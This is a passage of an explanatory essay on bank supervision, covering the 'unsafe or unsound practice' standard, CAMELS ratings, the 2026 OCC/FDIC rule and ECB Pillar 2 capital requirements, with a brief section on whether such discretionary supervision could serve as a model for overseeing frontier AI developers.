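# Open-ended safety-and-soundness standards and supervisory discretion as a model for AI oversight

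## What is bank supervision, and why do rules alone not suffice?

Bank supervision is continuing oversight by officials who can see a bank's internal information. They enforce written rules and also use their judgment about when to intervene. In the United States, their broadest power comes from the phrase "unsafe or unsound practice" in banking law, which lets them act against imprudent conduct even when it breaks no specific rule. Few other industries are overseen this way. Banks are treated differently because of what they do and who pays when one fails.

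### Bank failures and bank capital

A commercial bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends most of that money out for years. It earns the difference between the interest it charges and the interest it pays. If enough borrowers default, the bank can no longer repay its depositors. A bank with good loans can also fail if its depositors all withdraw at once, because it cannot turn the loans into cash fast enough.

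In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who once oversaw supervision at the Federal Reserve, describes how a bank's failure harms others. Firms that lent to the bank take losses. Depositors pull their money out of other banks that resemble it. A bank that needs cash quickly sells assets cheaply, which lowers the value of the same assets held by others. If many banks weaken together, sound businesses cannot borrow and a recession deepens. The bank's owners bear none of these losses to others, so they have no reason to consider them when deciding how much risk to take. Government deposit insurance makes this worse in one respect, because insured depositors have little reason to care whether the bank is careful.

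The main protection is capital, which is roughly money that comes from a bank's owners and absorbs losses before any depositor loses money. A bank with $100 million of loans, funded by $92 million of deposits and $8 million of shareholders' money, can write off $8 million and still repay its depositors in full. Because a government bond is safer than a loan to a start-up, regulators multiply the value of each asset by a risk weight and require capital in proportion to the total, known as risk-weighted assets. The 1988 Basel accord, the first international scheme of this kind, required capital of 8% of that total by the end of 1992. In the text published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, a loan to a private company has a weight of 100%, a mortgage on the borrower's home 50%, and a bond issued by a government in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, 0%. So a bank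 needs $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans, $4 million for $100 million of home mortgages, and none for $100 million of US Treasury bonds.

### Writing rules, enforcing them, supervising

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks and the state-chartered banks that have joined its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most of the remaining state-chartered banks. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks directly, and national authorities supervise the smaller ones. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks.

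These agencies also write rules and enforce them, and people often confuse the three jobs. A rule applies generally, such as a requirement that every bank of a certain kind hold a set amount of capital. Enforcement means establishing that a particular bank broke a rule and imposing a consequence. In *Evolving Bank Supervision*, a speech given as acting head of the OCC, Michael Hsu (2024) said that regulation sets the speed limit, while supervision is about driving safely. A driver can stay under the limit and still be dangerous in fog. Day to day, supervision consists of examinations, monitoring and frequent conversations with bank staff. The biggest banks have a dedicated team of examiners, and specialist teams compare a single kind of risk, such as cyber risk, across many banks. According to Hsu, the OCC examiners who lead the large-bank teams had an average of 29 years at the agency. Tarullo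 notes that most of what supervisors tell a bank is not legally binding, though banks usually go along with it.

The Federal Reserve's definition of bank supervision has narrowed over time. *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, by Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta (2025), compares two editions of the Fed's handbook. The 1954 edition listed eleven functions, including giving advice and requiring managers to correct unsound conditions, while the 2016 edition mostly describes checking that banks comply with rules and operate safely. In Conti-Brown and Vanatta's view, discretion makes supervision a distinct activity, and an agency without it would do little more than check compliance. Randal Quarles, a former Federal Reserve vice chair for supervision whom they quote, thinks discretion "sits uncomfortably with the responsibilities of government in a democracy", where citizens expect public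 power to be general, predictable and open. The fact that examiners have long used discretion doesn't settle this dispute, because their continued use of it needs a justification other than history.

### Why the rules leave a gap

According to Tarullo, one reason rules alone do not suffice is that regulators cannot measure what they want to limit, which is the chance that a bank will fail. An environmental agency, by contrast, can measure what comes out of a factory's chimney and compare it with the legal limit. A rule capping every bank's risk of failure at 1% would be useless, because no examiner could tell whether a bank was complying. Regulators therefore write rules about things they can measure that should rise or fall with the risk, mainly capital and holdings of cash or assets that a bank can sell quickly.

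A measure of risk can easily stop reflecting the actual risk in banking. A balance sheet shows how much a bank has lent against commercial property, but not how carefully its staff checked the borrowers. A bad loan may perform well for years until a downturn. Banks can also move money into a profitable line of lending faster than a manufacturer can retool.

Credit lines show the mechanism at work. A credit line is a promise to lend a customer up to a set amount on request. The Basel accord converted the undrawn part of such a promise into an equivalent amount of lending: 50% of it if the line's original maturity was over a year, 0% if it was a year or less. For a $100 million undrawn line to a company, the longer maturity therefore meant

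$100 million × 50% (conversion factor) × 100% (risk weight) × 8% = $4 million of capital.

Cut the line to 364 days and the requirement fell to zero. (Tarullo calls the 0% and 50% figures risk weights. The accord's term is credit conversion factors, but for an ordinary company the sum comes out the same.)

Banks responded by offering more 364-day credit lines. In *The Cost of Bank Regulatory Capital*, Plosser and Santos (2018), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found hardly any such lines in American loan data before the early 1990s and a great many soon after. The average maturity of credit lines in their sample fell from four years to three. Among repeat borrowers whose previous line had run for two years, 17.4% moved to a one-year line and 17.6% took out another two-year one. Short lines also became cheaper relative to long ones. The fee on undrawn money fell by about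 0.03 percentage points and the interest margin on drawn money by about 0.44, although the second figure drops to 0.18 in a narrower comparison. To check whether short-term borrowing was getting cheaper anyway, Plosser and Santos compared lines of one to two years with lines of three to four, all of which carried the same capital charge, and then looked at ordinary term loans. Neither test showed the same drop in relative cost.

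Once lines bunched just under the limit, a bank could comply to the letter and still hold less capital against its real exposure than regulators had intended. Tarullo supposes that regulators based the zero charge on past experience, when short lines ranged from very brief ones to some of nearly a year. A customer with 364 days has far more time to get into trouble and draw the money than a customer with 30. The New York study measures prices and maturities rather than losses, so the conclusion about capital is an inference, though it seems hard to fault.

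Regulators did replace the original accord's rule with a better one, but only sixteen years later. Basel II, finalised in June 2004, put a 20% conversion factor on most short lines under its standard method, and banks' use of 364-day lines fell sharply from about then. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators went further and imposed charges on all committed credit lines. Tarullo has heard that some banks then began offering lines that are formally "uncommitted" while privately assuring customers that the money will be there. The paper presents this as hearsay. If true, it makes a better case for supervision than the 364-day lines do. Economists could find the 364-day lines in a commercial loan database, but banks do not report uncommitted lines to regulators at all, so someone has to be inside the bank to notice them.

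A bank can meet its capital requirements and still be unsafe, even if it isn't trying to evade them. Regulators set risk weights on the assumption that banks lend competently, so a bank that never verifies its borrowers' income needs more capital than the rules require. Large banks may calculate some of their requirements with their own statistical models, which can be wrong. Changes in markets can also make the required capital inadequate. Silicon Valley Bank was reporting capital well above the minimum not long before it collapsed in March 2023.

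Many regulators, such as workplace safety inspectors, need inside access just to enforce rules. Tarullo considers bank supervision distinctive because supervisors must also find banks that stay within every limit yet take more risk than the limits were meant to allow, and get them to change. Correcting a few banks should also cost less than tightening a rule for all of them because some might evade it.

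The same argument implies limits on what supervisors should do. When regulators set capital rules, they choose how much risk of bank failure the public will accept in return for more lending. An examiner who quietly demands extra capital because the rule seems too lax is overriding that choice. Supervisors have to weigh risk against lending themselves only where no rule exists. These points concern the purpose of supervision, and Tarullo has serious doubts about how well supervisors do the job.

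### From one sanction to many

American supervisors were judging banks long before they had useful powers over them. State governments began overseeing banks in the early 1800s. The national banking law of 1863 added federal oversight through the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which chartered national banks and required them to deposit government bonds with the Treasury to back their banknotes. If a bank broke this or any other statutory requirement, the Comptroller could do little except put it into receivership, which meant closing it. Closing a bank cut off credit to the businesses around it, so Comptrollers could and did let violations pass.

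When a bank was imprudent but broke no requirement, an examiner could tell it to change its practices. If the bank refused, the Comptroller had a legal remedy only if the bank was violating the statute in some other respect, and that remedy was to shut it down. In the 1884 annual report, which Conti-Brown and Vanatta quote, the Comptroller called the point at which government discipline should begin "a matter of some delicacy". The FDIC, created in the 1930s, started with a similarly drastic power. It could withdraw a bank's deposit insurance, which would usually put the bank out of business.

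In 1966 Congress gave the agencies intermediate enforcement powers. They could order a bank to cease and desist from an unsafe or unsound practice, and could remove bank officials who had broken the law or whose unsafe conduct had certain harmful consequences. In 1978 Congress widened the removal power and added fines. Supervisors also gained leverage as banks came to need permission for more activities. Tarullo observes that a bank with a pending merger application may address supervisors' complaints more diligently than usual.

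Most of the detailed rules came later. In the United States, minimum capital ratios were guidelines until the 1980s, and the first binding capital regulation dates from 1985. Rules for banks now fill half a dozen volumes of the federal code. In the 1960s, the country's policy on how much risk banks could take was the sum of examiners' decisions about individual banks. Today the written rules contain most of that policy, but supervisors also have far stronger means of pressing banks to follow their judgment than they had then. Congress has never explained how the rules and supervisors' judgment relate to each other.

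### The CAMELS ratings

The 1978 legislation also required the agencies to examine banks under uniform principles, and since 1979 they have used a common rating system, now called CAMELS. The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (added in 1996). Examiners grade a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on each component and give it a composite grade, generally once a year. A poor grade raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums and can require it to get approval for new directors or senior managers. Since 1999, a financial group has also needed composite grades of 1 or 2 at its insured banks to combine commercial and investment banking.

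Management is probably the hardest of the six components to measure. It also influenced the composite rating more than any other component from 2000 to 2025, according to a May 2026 notice (Federal Register, 2026) from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the agencies coordinate. The FFIEC proposed ending the "special consideration" that examiners give to management, and generally reserving management grades of 3 or worse for weaknesses that result in "material financial risk". In *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, Rossi (2026) objected that supervisors would miss clear signs of future trouble. *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors called the phrase ambiguous. Their complaint is fair, because deciding which risks are material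 takes much the same judgment that the phrase is supposed to limit.

The OCC and FDIC nonetheless finalised rules in August 2026 that direct examiners towards material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). On 4 December the FFIEC (2026) announced its final revision of CAMELS, which has the same emphasis, and recommended that the agencies adopt it. OCC examiners will use the old version until the OCC adopts the new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

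### The appeal for frontier AI

Regulators face a similar difficulty with companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model could cause grave harm, but no instrument measures the chance of that. A rule can refer to the amount of computing power used in training, scores on tests for dangerous capabilities, or whether the developer has published a safety plan, but a developer might satisfy it while the danger grows. Much of the evidence is available only inside the company, and models change faster than legislators can write laws. Some researchers and legislators are therefore interested in giving officials inside access and the authority to act on risks that no rule names. The parallel with banking is weaker in one respect, because bank supervisors now defend a level of risk that regulators have already set in capital rules, with long records of loan losses to guide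 them. Nobody has set such a level for AI, so a supervisor of AI developers would start out more like a bank examiner of the 1960s, deciding case by case how much risk the public should bear.

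## What counts as an "unsafe or unsound practice", and who decides?

Congress has never defined "unsafe or unsound practice," though the phrase appears throughout section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act (12 U.S.C. 1818), the main enforcement statute for American banks. Regulators and judges have defined it since the 1960s, and in August 2026 the OCC and FDIC wrote a narrower definition into a rule.

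### What the phrase lets an agency do

The agencies' main instrument is the cease-and-desist order. Under the statute, reprinted in the Federal Reserve's *Section 8—Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution*, an agency can bring charges if it believes that a bank is engaging in an unsafe or unsound practice, has done so or is about to. After a hearing, or with the bank's consent, the agency can order the bank to stop and to correct the results. It can restrict the bank's growth, make it sell loans or cancel contracts, and require it to hire qualified managers. It can also order any other action it thinks appropriate, which makes its choice of remedies nearly as open-ended as the "unsafe or unsound" standard.

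The agency can issue a temporary order without waiting for a hearing, and the order binds the bank on receipt. To do so, the agency must also determine that the practice is likely to cause insolvency or a significant loss of assets or earnings, or to weaken the bank or hurt its depositors before the ordinary proceedings end.

Fines require some fault as well as an unsafe practice. A bank that acts recklessly can owe up to $25,000 a day if the conduct is part of a pattern, brings the bank a gain, or causes or is likely to cause more than a minimal loss. The maximum rises to $1 million a day or 1% of the bank's assets, whichever is less, if the bank acts knowingly and also knowingly or recklessly causes a substantial loss or gain. These are the statutory amounts, before adjustment for inflation. Agencies can also fine individuals, and can ban them from banking if their conduct was dishonest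 or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

The most severe sanction is the loss of deposit insurance, which only the FDIC can impose. Existing deposits stay insured for six months to two years, but new deposits are not insured.

The statute also lets the agency deem a bank to be engaging in an unsafe or unsound practice if its latest examination rated its asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity less than satisfactory and the bank has not corrected the problem. A poor management rating can therefore be enough to support a cease-and-desist order.

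### The Horne standard

While Congress was considering the 1966 law that created the cease-and-desist power, John Horne submitted a memorandum on what "unsafe or unsound practice" meant. He chaired the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which then regulated savings and loan associations. Members of both chambers read his description into the record. "Generally speaking", Horne wrote, the phrase covers any action or failure to act that is "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and whose "possible consequences", if it continued, would be "abnormal risk or loss or damage" to the institution, its shareholders or the agencies that run the insurance funds.

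An examiner who relies on Horne must show that the conduct was imprudent and that it could lead to abnormal risk or harm. The examiner doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. Every loan carries some risk, so the word "abnormal" is needed to exclude ordinary lending.

Suppose that a bank has never tested its backup system for sending and receiving payments. The main system has never failed, and the bank has lost nothing. Prudent banks test their backups, so the omission is imprudent. If both systems failed, the bank could not pay what it owed, customers might leave, and the losses could be large. A bank with a tested backup runs much less risk of these consequences. An examiner would have a good case under the Horne standard, although a cease-and-desist order would be a heavy response to a problem that the bank could probably fix in a weekend.

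### Deference and its limits in the courts

The two leading judicial approaches come from decisions the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued three years apart. The first, *Groos National Bank v. Comptroller of the Currency* (1978), arose from the Comptroller's long struggle with Clinton Manges, the chief shareholder of a San Antonio bank. According to Judge Gee's opinion, Manges had a criminal record when he acquired control of the bank in 1971. The Comptroller tried to keep him out of its affairs, but in 1973 a court overturned the restrictions on voting his shares. The Fifth Circuit concluded that Congress had meant to leave "the progressive definition and eradication" of unsafe or unsound practices to the agencies' expertise. On this view, the phrase can expand to cover new kinds of imprudent banking, and judges should be slow to interfere.

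*Gulf Federal Savings and Loan v. Federal Home Loan Bank Board* (1981) reached the opposite result. Gulf Federal had misrepresented how it calculated interest on loans. The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2025), the proposal that led to the new rule, puts the potential loss at $80,000 for an institution with $75 million of assets, or about 0.1%. The Board argued that such conduct could make the public lose confidence in the association. The court accepted the memorandum by Horne, a former chairman of the Board, as the authoritative definition. But it rejected the Board's argument because it would allow "open-ended supervision", letting the Board act whenever it thought the public might find a lender's contracts unfair. The court held that an unsafe practice must have a "reasonably direct effect" on the institution's financial soundness.

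*Groos* and *Gulf Federal* conflict less than lawyers sometimes suggest. *Groos* is mostly about who should decide what the phrase covers, and *Gulf Federal* limits how broadly they can interpret it, so a judge could follow both. Two years after *Gulf Federal*, the same court, the Fifth Circuit, noted in *First National Bank of Bellaire v. Comptroller of the Currency* (1983) that Congress had also wanted banks to have reasonable protection from arbitrary government action. It warned the Comptroller not to treat individual banks unfairly out of zeal for the banking system.

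The untested backup is a closer call under *Gulf Federal*, because a payment failure affects a bank's supply of cash far more directly than an unfair contract does. But the bank could argue that several things would have to go wrong first, and that an effect depending on all of them isn't "reasonably direct".

Courts have not settled on one reading since. The OCC and FDIC's survey of case law, whose newest case is from 2018, includes decisions from the Eighth Circuit in 1996 and the Eleventh in 1993 that apply Horne's words without elaboration. The Third Circuit in 1994 and the Seventh in 2012 looked for abnormal risk to the institution's finances. The D.C. Circuit has changed its own wording. In 1996 it followed *Gulf Federal* and asked whether the conduct threatened the institution's "financial integrity", but in *Blanton v. OCC* in 2018 it used "reasonably foreseeable undue risk".

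The conduct in *Blanton* was unsafe on any of these tests. A banker had let a customer overdraw by more than $2 million over two months, and the overdrafts at one point came to nearly 65% of the bank's core capital, which was already badly depleted. The choice of wording is more likely to decide a case in which the danger is real but nothing has happened yet.

For decades the agencies defended the broad reading. In an enforcement decision, the OCC (2014) reaffirmed its "long-held interpretation" of the phrase, which was based on Horne's memorandum and shared with the other banking agencies. The case concerned Patrick Adams, a former president of T Bank in Dallas, which had kept an account for a payment processor. In *The OCC Has Spoken*, Chiaviello (2015) thought that after more than thirty years of conflicting appellate rulings the definition should now be clear, at least as far as the regulators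 were concerned, and it stayed clear for about twelve years.

### The 2026 definition

The OCC and FDIC proposed a rule defining "unsafe or unsound practice" in October 2025. Covington's *OCC and FDIC Propose Rule to Define Unsafe or Unsound Practices* (2025), a law firm's summary, said the rule would generally let the agencies act only if a practice threatened material harm to a bank's finances or posed a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, from which the FDIC pays the insured depositors of failed banks. The final rule took effect on 2 November 2026.

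Under the final text in the Federal Register (2026), a practice, act or failure to act is unsafe or unsound if it is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and meets at least one of these conditions:

- if continued, it is likely to materially harm the bank's financial condition;
- if continued, it is likely to present a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund;
- it has already materially harmed the bank's financial condition.

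Some commenters wanted "practice" to exclude isolated events. The agencies refused because a single bad decision can cause a bank to fail. Their example was a bank that buys a portfolio in which one weak loan is likely to cause a material loss. They also considered the distinction "generally an academic question", since one event can usually be described as several.

The test of prudence comes directly from Horne. Banks asked for a published list of the accepted standards, or for a presumption that they were meeting them, and got neither. The agencies regard prudence as a matter of examiner judgment, based on "objective facts and sound reasoning". They agreed that a bank need not follow best practice, but kept the right to call a widespread practice imprudent. Flagstar Bank had complained that the proposal's explanation was circular, since it said that a practice was unsafe only if it was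 contrary to prudent operation, and could be unsafe only if it departed from prudent operation. The final rule doesn't really answer this. It narrows examiners' discretion considerably by restricting which imprudent practices count, but it doesn't clarify what makes a practice imprudent.

The largest change is from "possible consequences" to "likely" harm. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a bulletin to banks, contrasts "likely" with "merely possible". Some commenters wanted "likely" to mean a chance of at least 51%. Others thought any number would suggest false precision, and the agencies agreed with them. The agencies also declined to say how soon the harm must be likely to occur, because that would depend on how certain and severe it was.

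Harm to financial condition means financial losses or other damage to a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. These are all the CAMELS components except management. Damage to a bank's reputation counts only if it affects the bank's finances.

The agencies set no figure for "material" either. As a bank's size, complexity and other risk factors increase, smaller harms count as material, and examiners look more closely at individual business lines. A given percentage fall in capital might be material at one of the largest banks but not at a small community bank. One commenter called this counterintuitive, and another objected that it would let small banks run more risk relative to their size.

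Two commenters saw no need for the separate condition about the insurance fund, arguing that a bank that fails has already harmed its own finances. The agencies kept the condition to cover cases such as a bank that has not arranged emergency funding. Its finances may be healthy today, but in a crisis it could run out of cash and fail, causing a loss to the FDIC's insurance fund.

### The untested backup under the new rule

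Some invented numbers show how much turns on the word "likely". Say that the bank's main payment system has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year, that the untested backup would fail half the time, and that half of the resulting outages would last long enough to do material harm. The annual chance of material harm is

2% × 50% × 50% = 0.5%.

If testing cut the backup's failure rate from 50% to 5%, the annual chance of harm would fall to 0.05%. So the bank is running ten times the risk of an otherwise identical bank that tests its backup, which can fairly be called abnormal risk under Horne. But the harm is hard to call likely. The chance over ten years is about 4.9%, and the bank could go without testing for more than a century before the harm became more likely than not.

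If the main system is old and has a 30% chance of a serious failure each year, the annual chance of material harm becomes 7.5%, and the chance over ten years is 54%. An examiner would call harm unlikely over one year but likely over ten, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either period.

The agencies' remarks suggest that the bank in the first version would be safe from a cease-and-desist order. In the proposal, the OCC and FDIC expected that weak policies, procedures or internal controls would rarely be enough without significant weaknesses in a bank's financial condition. They allowed for technology failures, but only those severe enough that they would likely materially disrupt the bank's core operations and, in turn, materially harm its finances. The final rule's preamble gives examiners a little more room. It mentions unsupported operating systems and poor software patching as weaknesses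 that other controls may not readily offset, so examiners would have a better case if the untested backup supported a main system with those weaknesses.

An examiner might have a stronger case under the insurance-fund condition, which requires a likely *risk* of loss rather than a likely loss. The agencies' example of missing emergency funding also involves a precaution that matters only under stress. The examiner would still have to argue that a payment failure could cause the whole bank to collapse. If that argument failed, the examiner could make a "supervisory observation", the rule's term for informal advice that a bank is free to ignore.

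### What the rule leaves alone

The new definition does not affect the agencies' power to act against a bank that breaks a law or regulation or breaches a fiduciary duty. If a regulation required banks to test their backups, an examiner could cite a violation without estimating the probability of harm. The agencies could adopt such a requirement, because the definition does not limit what regulations they write. They also cannot repeal the statutory provision that lets them treat an uncorrected poor rating as an unsafe or unsound practice, although they can choose not to use it.

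Individuals stay under the old standards, so the same words in the statute now have different meanings for a bank and its staff. The proposal would have covered individuals too, but the agencies accepted commenters' point that one person rarely does material harm to a giant bank, even by causing a sizeable loss. Under the proposal, a careless lender at a large bank could have escaped any penalty, moved to a small bank and done the same thing there.

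The Federal Reserve is not a party to the rule, so the companies and banks under its supervision are not covered. According to the Federal Register text, the rule covers 986 institutions that the OCC supervises and 2,700 that the FDIC supervises. It binds only two of the three federal bank supervisors, although the agencies call their definition a "clear nationwide standard".

### The argument over the rule

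The agencies received 36 comments. Many supporters said that a written definition would help banks to decide what to fix first and to challenge examiners' findings. Edgens, writing for the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, argued that the broad reading had weakened supervision because examiners and bank staff spent their limited time on procedures and immaterial problems. Another supporter complained that findings about individual banks had moved decisions out of public rulemaking and into private conversations. The agencies largely agreed. The OCC expects the rule to save banks more than $100 million a year, mainly because the agency will issue fewer "matters requiring attention" (MRAs), the confidential findings that tell a bank to correct a weakness.

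Opponents feared that examiners would act too late. Several commenters said that examiners who must wait until material harm is likely will often have no time to prevent it, and may never address dangers that are improbable but severe. One recalled that written regulations could not keep up with changes in banks' products before the 2008 crisis. Others saw weak policies and procedures as early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied that these commenters had not demonstrated the link and that the agencies' own supervisory experience contradicted it, but their reply included no figures from that experience. A better answer was that MRAs have a lower threshold than enforcement actions, so examiners can still demand corrections earlier.

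Some opponents also worried that banks would weaken their controls to improve their financial results. The agencies replied that they expect banks to operate prudently, which barely addresses their objection that the rule reduces the incentive to do so.

The OCC concedes that the narrower standard for MRAs could delay the discovery of risks, leading to higher costs, losses and "in extreme cases, failure". It considers this unlikely because examiners will concentrate on the most serious financial risks, and adds that the outcome depends on its own oversight and on how banks' managers respond. The OCC may be right, but the rule has been in force only since November, so there is no record yet to check this against.

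One commenter observed that a large bank can cause or spread a problem without suffering much itself. In the backup example, other banks would be waiting for money that never arrived. The agencies replied that systemic risk is separate from safety and soundness, and that the financial system would benefit anyway if each bank dealt with its largest risks. The complaint is reasonable, but it also applies to Horne's definition, which mentions only the institution, its shareholders and the agencies that administer the insurance funds. Neither definition counts harm to outsiders for its own sake, which would be a serious gap in any version written for AI developers.

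Sufranski made the most basic objection in a comment asking the agencies to withdraw the proposal, arguing that Congress used a phrase with a specific meaning, Horne's, and that the agencies have no power to replace it. The statute gives this some support, because Congress included the word "likely" in the conditions for a temporary order but not in those for an ordinary one. If every unsafe practice already involves likely material harm, the extra finding for a temporary order adds much less than Congress presumably intended. The agencies, however, can point to *Gulf Federal* and to dictionaries, in which "unsafe" implies a sufficient degree of risk, though dictionary definitions don't establish how much risk is sufficient.

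The agencies cite *Groos* for their authority to choose a definition. This is a slightly odd use of the case, because the decision favoured agency discretion and the agencies are using it to reduce their own examiners' discretion. A future Comptroller who wanted to widen the definition again could cite the same sentence in *Groos*. Sufranski warned that the rule would constrain the agencies in the meantime, since they would first have to publish a new proposal, take comments and issue another rule.

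## How do supervisors set requirements for a single bank?

A cease-and-desist order is a cumbersome way to make one bank hold more capital, because it involves charges and a hearing. European supervisors instead review every large bank each year and can set a capital requirement specific to that bank, even if it has broken no rule.

This review is known as Pillar 2, a term from Basel II, the 2004 international accord. Pillar 1 is the minimum capital requirement for all banks, 8% of risk-weighted assets, and Pillar 3 requires banks to disclose information to the public.

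### The Basel design

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory review process* sets out how Pillar 2 should work. (The Committee is the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the Basel standards, which are not binding until governments enact them.) A bank's managers first list its risks, estimate how much capital it needs to cover them, test the estimate against severe but plausible shocks, and set a capital target. Supervisors then check the work through inspections, reports and discussions with managers, and should act if they are not satisfied. The Committee says supervisors should expect banks to hold more than the minimum capital, be able to require it, and step in before a bank's capital falls below the level needed to cover its own risks.

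A bank knows its loans better than any official does, so it makes sense to start with its own estimate, though the bank has an interest in keeping that estimate low. The Committee wants supervisors to examine each bank's analysis in detail, because a mistaken assumption can greatly change the result, but warns them not to end up running the bank.

Pillar 1 capital is meant to be roughly enough for a bank with good controls, a diversified business and ordinary risks. Pillar 2 deals with the ways real banks differ from that one. The simplest difference is concentration. A bank with €1 billion of company loans weighted at 100% needs €80 million of capital under Pillar 1, whether it lends to thirty industries or only to hotels on one stretch of coast.

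Pillar 1 also leaves out interest-rate risk on loans and deposits that the bank intends to keep, which sit outside its trading book. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of 20-year mortgages paying a fixed 3%, funded by deposits that cost it 1%. It earns €200 million a year before expenses. If it has to pay depositors 4%, it loses €100 million a year, even though every borrower is paying on time and the Pillar 1 charge on the mortgages hasn't changed.

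The Committee admits that strategic risk, such as a bad plan for expansion, is harder to quantify. Weak governance is too. A board that doesn't understand the bank's products makes every other risk worse, but nobody can measure that effect from a balance sheet.

Extra capital is an indirect remedy for a bad board. The Committee says that banks and supervisors should not treat it as a substitute for fixing fundamentally inadequate controls, and lists other remedies, such as internal limits and larger provisions for bad loans. It does let supervisors require extra capital temporarily while a bank makes fixes that take longer, and remove the requirement once the fixes work. The ECB has removed add-ons for some banks that corrected leverage-related deficiencies, according to Retail Banker International's *ECB reduces capital requirements* (2025).

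### The ECB's annual review

In the euro area, supervisors assess each bank yearly through the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process, or SREP. A team of ECB and national supervisors scores the bank's business model, governance, risks to capital and risks to liquidity. The team starts with an automatic score for the level of each risk, based on the bank's data, and can adjust it within a fixed range, which the ECB calls "constrained judgement". It then gives the bank an overall score from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk).

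The ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025) covers 105 banks. Their average score was 2.5, the best since 2016. No bank got the best score, 1, and about a quarter scored 3 or worse.

The review produces two capital figures. The Pillar 2 requirement is binding and covers risks that Pillar 1 misses or understates. Pillar 2 guidance is the additional, non-binding amount of capital that the ECB thinks a bank should hold to get through a severe downturn. Guidance depends mainly on stress tests, in which banks calculate how much capital they would lose in a hypothetical recession. However, the ECB's 2026 stress test on geopolitical risk could affect banks' requirements but not their guidance, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test*.

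For 2026, the average requirement is about 2.1% of risk-weighted assets and the average guidance is 1.1%, down from 1.3% the year before. The ECB attributes the fall in guidance to banks' high profits, which absorbed more of the losses in the 2025 stress test. Adding the general minimum and the buffers brings the total to 15.6%. Banks held 20.2% in mid-2025, so the average bank was well above its requirements. On 19 November the ECB (2026) announced that requirements would stay broadly stable for 2027.

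Averages don't show how supervisors adjust a requirement for one bank's peculiarities, which is what matters most here. ABN AMRO (2025), a Dutch bank, reported that its requirement would rise from 2.25% to 2.60% for 2026, mainly because of its interest-only mortgages. Borrowers with these mortgages repay the principal only at the end of the term, when some may be unable to. The requirement for ING, another Dutch bank, will stay at 1.70% in 2027 (ING, 2026).

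Some add-ons are narrower still. In the 2025 review, six banks received add-ons of 0.10% to 0.20% for making too little progress in managing loans to heavily indebted companies, and nine received add-ons of 0.03% to 0.18% for setting aside too little against bad loans. The ECB also gave 100 banks instructions unrelated to the amount of capital, most often about how they manage credit risk. For many banks these instructions are probably the more demanding part of the review, since a bank with plenty of spare capital can meet a small add-on without doing anything.

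The ECB publishes averages, distributions and its general method, and since 2020 it has listed individual banks' requirements. It doesn't publish their scores, guidance or the letters that explain the decisions. A few banks disclose more than they have to. For example, Artea bankas (2025), a Lithuanian bank, announced both its requirement of 2.55% and its guidance of 1.75%.

### The sum for one bank

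An invented euro-area bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a Pillar 2 requirement of 2% and Pillar 2 guidance of 1%. The buffers sit between the requirement and the guidance, and banks build them up in good times to draw on in bad ones. This bank's buffers total 4%: the 2.5% conservation buffer that applies to every bank, 1% because the bank is important to its national economy, and 0.5% that the national authority has imposed during a lending boom.

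| Layer | Rate | Amount | Running total | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General minimum (Pillar 1) | 8% | €8bn | €8bn | Breach of law; the bank may lose its licence or be closed |
| Pillar 2 requirement | 2% | €2bn | €10bn | Breach of a binding requirement; the ECB can order remedies and escalate |
| Buffers | 4% | €4bn | €14bn | Automatic limits on dividends, bonuses and some interest payments |
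| Pillar 2 guidance | 1% | €1bn | €15bn | No automatic penalty; supervisors want an explanation and a plan |

Suppose the bank starts with exactly €15 billion and then makes losses, while its risk-weighted assets stay the same. After losing €0.5 billion, it is below its guidance. Supervisors will watch it more closely and ask how it plans to recover, but it can still pay dividends. Supervisors allow this because, if the guidance were binding, a bank would have to cut lending as soon as a recession began, when its customers most needed credit.

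After losing €2.5 billion, the bank has €12.5 billion left, including €2.5 billion of its €4 billion in buffers. Under EU law, a bank with a quarter or less of its buffers left can pay out none of its new profits. The limit is 20% of profits if it has up to half left, 40% if it has up to three quarters, and 60% above that. This bank has more than half but less than three quarters left, so if it earned €1 billion the following year, it could distribute at most €400 million.

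Losses of €5.5 billion leave the bank with €9.5 billion in capital. That is €1.5 billion more than the general minimum, but the bank is still in breach because the ECB decided that 8% was too little for it. The ECB can demand a plan to restore capital, restrict the bank's business, fine it and, as a last resort, withdraw its licence.

If losses reach €7.5 billion, the bank also falls below the general minimum. By then the ECB may well have declared it "failing or likely to fail", the legal trigger for the authorities to take over the bank or have it wound up.

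The type of capital matters too. Common equity, meaning ordinary shares and retained profits, absorbs losses most reliably. Banks can meet part of their requirements with other instruments, such as certain long-term bonds, but at least 56.25% of the Pillar 2 requirement must normally be common equity, the same proportion as in the general minimum. Buffers and guidance are common equity throughout. This bank therefore needs

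4.5% + (2% × 56.25%) + 4% + 1% = 10.625%

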